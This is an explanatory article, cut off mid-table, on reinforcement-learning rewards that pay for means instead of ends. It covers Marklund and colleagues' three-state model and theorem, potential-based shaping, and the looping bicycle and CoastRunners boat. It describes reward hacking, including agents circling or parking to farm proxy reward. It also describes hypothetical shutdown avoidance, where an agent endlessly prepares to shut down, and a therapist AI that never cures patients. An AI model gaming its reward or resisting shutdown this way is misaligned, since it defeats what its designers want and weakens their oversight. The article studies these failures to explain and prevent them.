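# When reward functions treat means as ends: the conditions that make it likely and harmful

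## Means, ends and the reward an agent is trained on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward. The designer decides what earns reward, either by writing a rule by hand or by fitting one to human judgements. Either way, designers tend to reward steps that usually lead to what they want, and an agent that can collect enough reward from the steps may never reach the goal. This problem involves an old philosophical distinction between ends, which a person wants for their own sake, and means, which the person wants only because they help to reach an end. Writers on AI usually call them terminal goals and instrumental goals.

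*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching what she picks. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may not be able to stand it and eat them because she believes they are good for her. The assistant sees the same choice in both cases but should act differently. If Alice enjoys vegetables, she would like them more often, but if she cares about her health, she might be glad of a healthier ice cream.

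If the two Alices learned that vegetables did nothing for their health, the one who eats them for the taste would continue, while the one who eats them for her health would stop. An assistant that observes Alice only while she believes vegetables are healthy never gets this evidence about which Alice she is. A preference for a means depends on a belief about the world, and that belief can be wrong or stop being true.

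### States, rewards and value

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018), describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects them. In chess, the state is roughly the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the opponent's replies are part of the environment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action.

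Chess is one of the few tasks for which anybody can write down the right reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to all the rest. Capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, because a player cares about the queens only so far as they affect the result. The capture is still an excellent move because it increases value, the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onward.

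A made-up example shows the difference between reward and value. Suppose that from a level position a player wins half the time and loses half the time (ignoring draws). The value of the position is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The player then captures the queen for free, and from there wins nine games in ten. The value has risen to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the reward for the capture was 0. The whole 0.8 is a forecast of how the game will end. For a beginner who wins only six games in ten from the same position, the value is 0.2, because value always depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Researchers often mean the value under the best possible policy, written V\*.

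Many methods also discount later rewards. The agent then maximises the expected size of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. If the chess game ends on the twenty-first step from now, the result counts for γ²⁰ of its full size. With γ = 0.99 the position after the capture is worth 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.65. With γ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.10, and with γ = 0 it is worth nothing, since only the next reward counts. To a very short-sighted agent, then, a means has next to no value unless somebody pays for it on the spot.

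Other tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. Marklund and colleagues work with the average reward of a policy π, which is its reward per time step over an unlimited run:

$$\bar{r}(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_1) + r(s_2) + \dots + r(s_n)\right]}{n}$$

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through when it follows π, r(s) is the reward in state s, and 𝔼 denotes expected value.

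If a player starts a new game as soon as the last one ends, forever, its policies can be compared by average reward per step. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a patient style that wins nine games in ten but needs 80 steps a game earns 0.8/80 = 0.01 per step. A brisk style that wins only three in four, but takes 40 steps a game, earns 0.5/40 = 0.0125, so it is the better policy. The length of a game matters here, as it doesn't in a single undiscounted game, and a large reward followed by a long wait can average very little per step. The value of a state also has a slightly different meaning. It is the expected surplus over the best achievable average, so it is high if rewards will follow sooner or more often than usual.

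### Why anyone pays for means

These points favor rewarding only the end and letting the agent work out the value of everything else, but rewards for the end are often rare. An agent that starts with random moves against a competent chess player loses almost every game, and when every result is −1, it has no way to tell a better move from a worse one.

Reddy, Celani and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained a simulated glider to climb in rising columns of air. They wanted altitude, so they rewarded the altitude gained over each flight and heavily penalized touching the ground. The agent failed to learn on flights of realistic length. Rewarding the upward speed and upward acceleration of the air around the glider at every one-second step worked best. With that reward, learning settled after a few hundred flights of two and a half minutes each, and the glider spiralled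 upward inside the column. Rising air is a means to altitude, but rewarding it is unusually safe because a glider can hardly stay in strongly rising air without climbing.

Rewards for intermediate steps are common. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) note that many practical tasks depend on rewarding the agent for reaching "one-way subgoals", states on the way to the goal that it can visit only once per episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

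Designers who learn the reward from human choices face the same problem as those who write it themselves. People choose with the future in mind. A car buyer thinks about how well each car will age, and a diner thinks about health, so their choices reflect value as well as reward. A learning method that treats these choices as evidence of reward alone will include some of the value in its reward estimate. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. They write r for the true reward, which scores states by what the human wants for its own sake, and r̂ for the proxy reward, which the designer uses to train the agent. A proxy is conflated if it mixes the value of a state into its reward.

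Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals at all. The designer should use the reward signal to tell the agent what to achieve, "not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board may find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

The earlier figures show how that could happen. Suppose a designer knows that capturing the queen is worth about 0.8 and therefore adds a reward of 0.8 for it to the 1 or −1 for winning or losing. The agent can play a quiet move, after which it wins 55 games in 100, or a greedy one that takes the queen but walks into an attack, after which it wins 20. If no queen is captured later, the quiet move is worth 0.10 under both reward functions. The greedy move is worth −0.6 under the true reward but 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 under the proxy, so the agent takes the queen and usually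 loses. It could play even worse and collect more proxy reward by letting the opponent's pawns become new queens and capturing those as well. The rules of chess limit this extra reward, since one side can have no more than nine queens in a game.

Sutton and Barto would put the designer's knowledge in the agent's starting policy or initial value estimate rather than in the reward. The advantage is that experience can correct an estimate. If the queen is bait, an agent that merely expected 0.8 from taking it will lower that estimate after enough lost games, whereas an agent that receives a reward of 0.8 each time has no error to correct. A good initial estimate doesn't always speed up learning, though, and designers have kept looking for safe ways to reward progress. One is potential-based shaping, which subtracts as much reward for a step back as it adds for a step forward.

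The advice can also be hard to follow, because the same event can be an end for one designer and a means for another. Sutton and Barto themselves mention researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at each time step for forward motion. Forward motion was an end if the researchers wanted a robot that walks, but a means if they wanted it to reach a particular place.

### What produces the mistake, and what makes it harmful

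Rewarding a means can apparently turn out fine, as with the glider, but Marklund and colleagues give a model in which even slightly conflating means and ends leads to the worst possible result. On that basis they reject, as a general rule, the plausible hypothesis that rewarding states people value may usually be harmless because it guides the agent along the route a person would take. They then ask separately whether proxy rewards typically contain value, and whether that does severe damage in real environments.

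Whether a designer or learning method produces a proxy reward that conflates means with ends depends on people and procedures, such as how slowly the agent learns without help, what raters see and when, and what the algorithm assumes about their answers. The harm from a given amount of conflation depends much more on the task and on how the agent plans, including whether it can collect the same reward repeatedly, how long it must wait to reach the end, and how far ahead it looks. Evidence about the origin of conflation is easily mistaken for evidence about its harm. A finding that raters reward means doesn't establish that anything will go wrong. Toy models that end in disaster also leave open whether anyone would write such a reward.

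*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid world in which an agent's job is to water tomatoes. The true reward function gives a reward for each tomato once, on the agent's first visit to its square. A reward function learned with a standard method from a large set of preferences between behaviours instead rewarded the agent whenever it entered a square with a tomato. The agent went to one tomato and stayed there, leaving the others dry.

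As to origin, the result suggests that plenty of preference data will not by itself keep the mistake out. The harm came from the agent's freedom to collect on the same square for ever. If the garden had allowed only one visit to each square, the learned reward would have paid for the same visits as the true one, and the error would have cost nothing. (One can quibble with the example. "Enter a square with a tomato" looks to me-too eyes like a means, but it is arguably just the end with the word "first" missing.)

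### Two neighbouring problems

A proxy can be wrong without rewarding any means. Van Roy opens his notes with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. Gold may well be a means, but the wish ruins him because it leaves out the other things he cared about. The Atari game Private Eye is a less clear case. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and occasionally jumped at the suspect and missed. In the extended version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues (2025) infer from the missed jumps that the agent was rewarded for "almost catching the suspect". They distinguish this from conflation, presumably because a near miss resembles a catch but doesn't help bring one about. The remedy would also differ. The learned reward needs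 to recognise a catch more accurately, whereas with Alice's vegetables the assistant identified the event correctly but misread why she wanted it.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and collecting every key worked well. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco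 and colleagues think the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because they gave a more frequent signal than chests and were correlated with reward in training.

This agent behaves just like one whose designer rewarded it for collecting keys, but their scores on the rewards they were trained on distinguish them. An agent with a conflated proxy does well on the proxy and badly on what the designer wanted, whereas the key collector does badly on its own training reward once the mazes change. More varied training can therefore help. In another of the group's games, the agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to a coin, and placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later proved that ordinary training can leave such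 an error in place if the situations that expose it are rare enough. They also tested methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and these made the error less common without removing it. But such remedies need a reward that is right in the situations that expose the error. If the reward function itself rewards collecting keys, training on extra mazes full of spare keys won't correct the behavior.

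## A three-state model in which a small reward for a means ruins the outcome

Even a small mistaken reward for a means can determine what an agent does. Marklund and colleagues show this with a task that has three states and two actions, which is about the simplest that can include a means, an end and a delay between them.

The agent spends most of its time in the "common state", where the reward is 0. To reach the terminal goal (the end), which gives a large reward M, it must first pass through the instrumental goal (the means), which gives a reward of −1.

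| State | Reward | Action *move* | Action *stay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | to the means with probability ε, otherwise no change | no change |
| Means | −1 | to the end | no change |
| End | M | back to the common state | back to the common state |

A salesperson's work roughly fits this model. A long search for a client (the common state) leads to a tedious meeting (the means) and then a signed contract (the end), after which the search starts again. Each day of searching has probability ε of producing a meeting, so the search takes 1/ε days on average.

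The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Take M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves waits 15 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. The round trip takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, which makes 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. For other values of M and ε the best average is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

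Staying in the common state forever gives an average reward of 0, and going to the means state and staying there gives an average reward of −1. No state has a reward below −1, so no policy can do worse than staying in the means state. Marklund and colleagues call a policy that stays there severely misaligned.

### When sitting in meetings pays

Suppose a proxy reward function gives some reward for the means and still gives 0 in the common state. Over an average round trip of 17 steps, an agent that keeps moving receives the reward for the means once and the reward for the end once, while an agent that stays at the means receives the reward for the means 17 times. Staying is therefore the better policy under this proxy when 16 times the reward for the means exceeds the reward for the end. For general ε, staying is better when the reward for the means is more than a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the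 reward for the end.

The long wait makes the small reward for the means harmful. Each trip to the end yields a large reward but keeps the agent away from the means for 16 steps. If the wait were 999 steps, a reward of just over a thousandth of M would be enough to keep the agent at the means.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the effect with a proxy that equals the true reward everywhere except at the means, where it is M/20. They write that the best policy under this proxy is to stay at the means when M is large and ε is small. By the fraction above, staying is best only if 1/20 exceeds ε/(1+ε), which requires ε below 1/19. The size of M doesn't matter because M cancels. Their diagram of the model uses ε = 1/15, which is too large. With M = 20, staying would earn 1 per step under the proxy, while the round trip would earn (1 + 20)/17, or about 1.24, so the agent would keep signing contracts.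 The illustration is right for longer waits. At ε = 1/30, the round trip takes 32 steps and earns only 21/32 per step, or about 0.66, so staying is better.

### Mixing value into the reward

A bonus of M/20 is an arbitrary figure, whereas in conflation the payment for a means comes from its value. Formally, Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates r and V\* if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β above 0 and up to 1 such that, in every state s,

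$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

The weight β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is pure value. The constants c and k are there so that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change β, since neither ever changes which policy has the highest average reward. The definition also requires that V\* is not just a rescaled copy of r, since mixing the two would then change nothing. The extended version of the paper proves that, under this requirement, a conflated proxy has exactly one β.

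*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models forward-looking choices between short clips of behaviour. The three-state paper proves that, under idealised conditions, a standard method of learning from such choices produces a proxy with β = 1, which is one way value can get into it. Most of the paper, though, takes a conflated proxy as given and analyses how much harm it does.

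Value is again the surplus over the best achievable average. An agent at the means has already got through a wait that an agent in the common state still faces. That wait averages 15 steps, each worth 19/17 to an agent that acts well, so the means has a value 285/17, or about 16.8, higher than the common state. The end has a value 20 − 19/17, or about 18.9, higher than the common state, because an agent there collects 20 and uses up one step. The state with the worst reward therefore has almost the highest value, and even a little value in the mixture raises that state's reward a lot.

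The next table gives the mixed rewards for M = 20, ε = 1/15 and c = 1, with k chosen so that the common state has a reward of 0.

| β | Proxy reward at the means | Proxy reward at the end | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, parking | True average of the policy the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
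| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.126. Below that, conflation does no harm, because the agent still does exactly what the designer wants even though the proxy is wrong. Just above it, the result changes from the best possible to the worst. A designer who increased β gradually and watched the agent would see no warning. The proxy wouldn't look absurd either, since at the switch it still rewards the end 16 times as much as the means.

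Solving for β in general, the agent parks if

$$\beta > \frac{(1+2\epsilon)(1+\epsilon+\epsilon M)}{M(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}$$

For large M and small ε, the right-hand side is close to 1/M + ε. The first term is the share of value needed to cancel the penalty of 1 at the means. The second is the additional share needed for parking to yield more reward than the round trips.

| M | ε | Best true average | β above which the agent parks |
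|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1/5 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 0.126 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.33 | none |

With M = 1000 and an average wait of a thousand steps, two parts of value in a thousand are enough to flip the result. With ε = 1 the wait is a single step, and no mixture flips the result, because even a proxy of pure value gives 6.33 per step for parking and 6.67 for the round trip. The threshold is very low only when M is large and ε is small. It falls only to about 0.07 if ε stays at 1/15 and M grows without limit, and to 0.05 if M stays at 20 and ε shrinks towards zero.

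### The theorem and its proof

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this to any proxy that conflates r and V\* to at least a fixed degree, which can be arbitrarily small but must be above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1.

The paper's phrase "even slight conflation" means that for any degree of conflation, however slight, there is a world in which that degree is ruinous. Readers could easily take it to mean that in a given world any trace of value in the reward would be fatal, but the row for β = 0.10 shows that this is false.

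Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem by computing everything explicitly. They start from the share of time that the always-moving agent spends in each state in the long run, which is 1/(1+2ε) in the common state and ε/(1+2ε) in each of the other two. Weighting the rewards by these shares gives r\*, the best average. The values then follow from a bookkeeping rule, known as the Poisson equation: the value of a state equals its reward, minus r\*, plus the expected value of the next state under the best policy. Applied to the end and to the means, the rule gives

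$$V_*(\text{end}) - V_*(\text{common}) = M - r_*$$

$$V_*(\text{means}) - V_*(\text{end}) = -1 - r_*$$

The next step puts these differences into the definition of conflation. Taking differences gets rid of k, and c only rescales the result:

$$c\,[\hat r(\text{end}) - \hat r(\text{common})] = M - \beta r_*$$

$$c\,[\hat r(\text{means}) - \hat r(\text{end})] = -(1-\beta)(M+1) - \beta(1+r_*)$$

What remains is to compare the policies. Parking beats the round trip under the proxy if

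$$\hat r(\text{means}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{common}) + \epsilon\,\hat r(\text{end})}{1+\epsilon}$$

which is the rule about 16 payments again, without the assumption that the common state pays 0. Substituting the differences shows that the inequality holds whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², with β standing for the minimum degree. Parking also has to beat staying in the common state. This comes for free: the end has both more reward and more value than the common state, so every mixture ranks it higher too, and a number above a weighted average of the two is above the smaller one.

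For β = 0.01, the proof's bounds require M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300. By the exact formula, M = 160 is enough when ε = 0.0033. Placing 1% of value on the means can therefore ruin the outcome in much less extreme worlds than the proof suggests.

### The same result as a picture

Marklund and colleagues also explain the theorem geometrically. A policy spends some long-run share of its time in each of the three states, and the shares add up to 1, so one can draw the policy as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state, with the common state at the bottom left, the means at the bottom right and the end at the top.

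Most of the triangle is out of reach because the agent always returns from the end to the common state. The possible policies fill a smaller triangle on the same base, with corners for staying in the common state, staying at the means, and always moving. For ε = 1/15, the always-moving corner has shares of 15/17 for the common state and 1/17 each for the means and the end, so the small triangle is a seventeenth as high as the large one.

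A reward function acts as an arrow in this drawing, and the best policy is the corner furthest in the arrow's direction. For M = 20, the true reward points about 2.4 degrees left of vertical, so the always-moving corner is best. But the side that runs from this corner down to the parking corner is nearly flat. An arrow 3.2 degrees right of vertical is perpendicular to that side, and parking is best for any arrow further right. The arrow for V\* points 54 degrees to the right. Mixing value into the reward turns the arrow from the true reward's direction towards that of V\*, and the best policy changes from always moving to parking after less than 6 of the 57 degrees between them.

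A smaller ε flattens the reachable triangle, and a larger M moves the reward arrow closer to vertical, so both shorten the swing. With ε = 1, the reachable triangle is a third as high as the large one. The perpendicular is then 30 degrees right of vertical and the arrow for V\* is less than 28 degrees right, so even the arrow for pure value does not reach the perpendicular.

### Two properties that make a task fragile

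From the example, Marklund and colleagues draw two properties of a task that make it sensitive to conflation:

- **P1.** Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- **P2.** Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

Removing each property shows what it contributes. Setting ε = 1 weakens P1, and parking then never wins for any M and β. Letting the agent stay at the end is a more drastic change. The end then has both the highest reward and the highest value, so it ranks first in every mixture of the two, and the agent goes there and stays.

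P2 has several parts. Suppose the means is hard to hold on to because the action *stay* sends the agent back to the common state, as if every meeting ended by itself and the next one needed a new client. The agent could still collect the reward for the means repeatedly, but it would have to search again each time. Going through the end before searching again takes only one extra step, and that step gives more reward than any other. The agent therefore goes on to the end at every β.

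The low reward of the means, by contrast, makes parking more harmful but less likely. If the reward at the means is changed from −1 to 1 and the reward at the end from 20 to 18, a round trip still earns 19, but the agent parks at a β of only 0.008, because the value has no negative reward to offset. Parking then earns 1 per step and the best policy earns 1.12, so the designer loses only about a tenth. The glider that Reddy, Celani and colleagues trained was in roughly this situation, where parking loses little.

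A means with no value would also be safe, because there would be nothing to mix in. But a real means always has some value, or people wouldn't use it.

### A therapist who never cures and a machine that never quite switches off

Marklund and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of how this could happen outside a toy model. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check their locks. In exposure therapy, the therapist confronts the patient with the thought that triggers the compulsion and asks them to hold back, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. Suppose a developer learns a proxy reward from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The proxy will probably reward short abstentions, since good treatments begin with them. But a cured patient stops coming, so the system gets no further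 reward from them. A system that maximises this proxy might therefore have patients abstain for one minute week after week and never build up to longer periods.

The authors expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this particular behaviour. They worry that the system would then settle on another means, which would need its own fix.

The second example is shutdown. According to a familiar argument, an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Self-preservation is then a means to the agent's goal. Marklund and colleagues describe another reason an agent might avoid shutdown. Suppose the human's end is that the agent shuts down. Steps towards shutdown then have value, and a conflated proxy rewards them. If the agent can repeat such steps, for example by saving its work, reopening it and saving it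 again, it gets more reward by endlessly preparing to shut down than by shutting down.

Both examples depend on success ending the reward, which has little to do with conflation. If the therapist's reward also counted every healthy day after the treatment, a cure would bring reward indefinitely and P1 would fail. Similarly, if a machine's reward function scored every step spent off, being off would have the highest reward and the highest value, so any mixture of the two would favour it. The shutdown example works if the reward is for the event of shutting down, or if rewards are no longer counted after the agent stops. The second condition is realistic because a training run usually ends when the agent stops.

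The therapist's incentives also depend on how it is deployed. If it has a waiting list and a new patient takes the free place the next day, the system loses very little reward by curing someone, because the new patient can supply short abstentions just as well. Any reward for the cure itself then favours curing people. In the model, the waiting list raises ε. Whether this therapist is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether its developer adds up reward per patient or over the whole practice, and inspecting the rewards for abstentions would not reveal which.

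### How far the result reaches

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only one environment. They expect the problem in a broad range of more complex ones but leave a general theorem to future work. The example suggests P1 and P2 to them, but they don't prove that these two properties are enough to cause harm. The world with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 has both properties and is still safe at β = 0.10, so predicting harm also requires the parameter values.

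Another limit is that the definition of conflation requires the same β in every state, which the authors think is too strict for real settings. This requirement hardly matters with three states because, if we ignore shifts and changes of scale, all possible proxies lie on a circle and the mixtures of r and V\* fill a whole arc of it. Even the M/20 proxy is on that arc, with a β of about 0.112 for M = 20 and ε = 1/15. With a hundred states, the proxies form a 98-dimensional space but the mixtures still form a single curve, so a reward function learned from data will practically never fall exactly on it.

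The theorem doesn't apply directly to the tomato-watering agent, although *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents it as a case of the misalignment that Marklund and colleagues describe. The example does have the right structure, with an end that is rewarded only once and a state where the agent can stay. But the same behaviour came from a different error. The simulated raters compared complete runs of 100 steps and scored them by the true reward, so they had no future to anticipate, and the learned reward can't have picked up value from their foresight.

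The three-state paper calls −1 severe because nothing worse is possible in its model, but how bad the worst outcome is depends on how the model is set up. If the penalty for the means were 0.01 instead of 1, the theorem would still hold, and the "worst possible" policy would be barely worse than doing nothing. The same group has since argued against judging performance by the best or worst case. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a shortfall from the best case may still leave people better off, and that the worst case describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual concern is an agent that does harm as a by-product. They propose using what would happen if nobody deployed an agent as the baseline. Anything below it is detrimental, though not necessarily catastrophic (their example is a robot that knocks over a vase). To judge how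 bad the loss is, they compare it with the drop from the baseline to a course of events unrelated to what people want.

The three-state model doesn't specify what happens without an agent. If the world would stay in the common state, the baseline is 0 and the parked agent leaves its owner worse off by 1 per step. If somebody was already making the round trips by hand and the agent takes over, the loss is about 2.12 per step. The agent does harm in both cases, which doesn't follow just from its falling short of the optimum. The model is too simple to show whether the harm is catastrophic.

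Two other papers from 2026 offer more general theory, but neither proves the missing theorem about conflation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer who fixes an objective in advance and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a safe objective would have to carry an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. One condition is that the rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent of each other. The argument does not involve means and value. As in the three-state model, though, the danger comes from competence. In that model, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that tosses a coin between *move* and *stay* at every step takes 33 steps for an average round trip and earns 18 from it, or about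 0.55 per step, while an agent that perfectly optimises a proxy with β = 0.15 earns −1.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask when a nearly correct valuation can pass a test before deployment and still be disastrous. In their simplest case, the world has finitely many states, and people regard none of them as perfect. A test that tolerates a mistake about even one state will then pass some valuation that is catastrophic under strong optimisation. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches and values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but rates the fourth, in which the trains crash, above the others.

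That result shows that at least one of the proxies that pass is catastrophic, whereas Marklund and colleagues start from a kind of proxy that people have a reason to produce. The mechanism also differs. In Cross and colleagues' model, the agent ends up in whichever state it values most, and the crash is disastrous because the agent ranks it first. In the three-state model, the end has the highest proxy reward at every β, even at β = 1, so an agent that could simply choose its state would choose the end. The agent stays at the means only because returning to the end takes so long.

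## The bicycle and the boat race: progress rewards that can be collected repeatedly

In the three-state model, the agent collects its reward by staying where it is, but in two well-known cases from practice, agents collected rewards by going in circles.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist two tasks at once, staying upright and riding to a particular place 1,000 metres from the start. A Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), describes how the agent learned to balance. The agent received the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and chose at each time step how hard to turn the bars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds,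 and in one training run the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres.

Such an agent will almost never reach a target a kilometre away by luck, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They didn't penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

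Suppose the reward was one point for each metre of approach. Half of every circle brings the bicycle closer to the goal, by 40 metres if the radius is 20 metres and by 100 metres if it is 50. The other half takes it back without losing points. A ride straight to the goal earns 1,000 points from approaching and then ends. Ten of the larger circles, or 25 of the smaller ones, earn the same after about 3.1 kilometres of riding, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

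By the same arithmetic, though, circling wasn't the best way to earn this reward. It yields about 0.32 points per metre ridden, while riding straight to the goal yields 1 point per metre until the agent arrives. A better optimiser would have ridden most of the way to the goal before it started circling. The agent had apparently settled on the first behaviour that earned anything, so a reward of this kind can do damage long before an agent is good at exploiting it.

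### A lagoon with three targets

OpenAI's boat had a similar loop, but OpenAI hadn't written the reward. Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat racing game, try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark.

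*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Each circuit therefore earned the points for three targets. If all targets are worth the same and a normal race passes 30 of them, ten circuits earn as much as the whole race, and every further circuit earns more. OpenAI reports that the agent scored higher this way than it could have by completing the course normally. Better training on the same score would not have made the agent return to the race. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that it raced better than people.

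The targets are a slightly odd example of a means, since hitting one is a sign of progress but doesn't help a boat to finish. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, and this seems fair for the purpose of finding a remedy. In both cases, the agent was rewarded for an event that normally accompanies progress, and it could repeat the event without making progress.

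Both cases are mainly evidence about harm. They also show how the mistake can arise, since capable researchers made it once to help an agent through a long task and once by trusting an existing score, but two anecdotes can't show how common it is.

### Charging for steps back

A remedy existed well before the boat race. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added rewards and proposed a safe form. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

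$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ignoring discounting, this adds points when the potential rises and subtracts the same number when it falls by the same amount. A cyclist riding in a circle of radius 50 gains 100 points on one half and loses them on the other.

In Klassen's example, four places lie in a row. Each move between neighbouring places loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth place to the goal, earns 100. Going straight to the goal from the first place earns 97. If each move to the right between places earns 3 extra points, the direct route earns 106. But moving right and back left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that makes *k* such detours before finishing earns 106 + *k*, and it always gains by delaying the finish. Raising the reward at the goal doesn't help, because the agent can still collect it after another detour. If each move to the left also loses 3 extra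 points, the detour loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

The general argument is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state on arrival and loses it on departure, so after N moves only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes the total of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. An agent that gets close to the optimum with shaping is equally close without it, which matters because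 few agents reach the optimum.

Shaping adds the same total to every policy, but it still helps because the agent is rewarded for a good move immediately instead of at the end. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved for several common algorithms that an agent with these shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential included in its value estimates. In effect, the designer follows Sutton and Barto's advice about initial estimates, although the knowledge reaches the agent as reward.

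The ideal potential would be V\*. With Φ = V\*, the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores its advantage, which is negative, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But in the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, using V\* as the reward has disastrous results.

### Position, arrival and net progress

Take the three-state model again, with M = 20 and an average wait of 15 steps. The means has a value 16.76 higher than the common state. Suppose the designer adds a payment of 16.76 for the means, in one of three ways. The table also includes a small change to the model, in which the agent can step out of the means into a doorway, where the reward is 0, and return on the next step. (The salesperson leaves the meeting and walks straight back in.)

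| Extra payment | Average, staying at the means | Average, stepping out and back in | Average, round trips to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| For every step at the means | 15.76 | 7.88 | 2.10 |
| For every arrival at the means | −1 | 7.88 | 2.10 |
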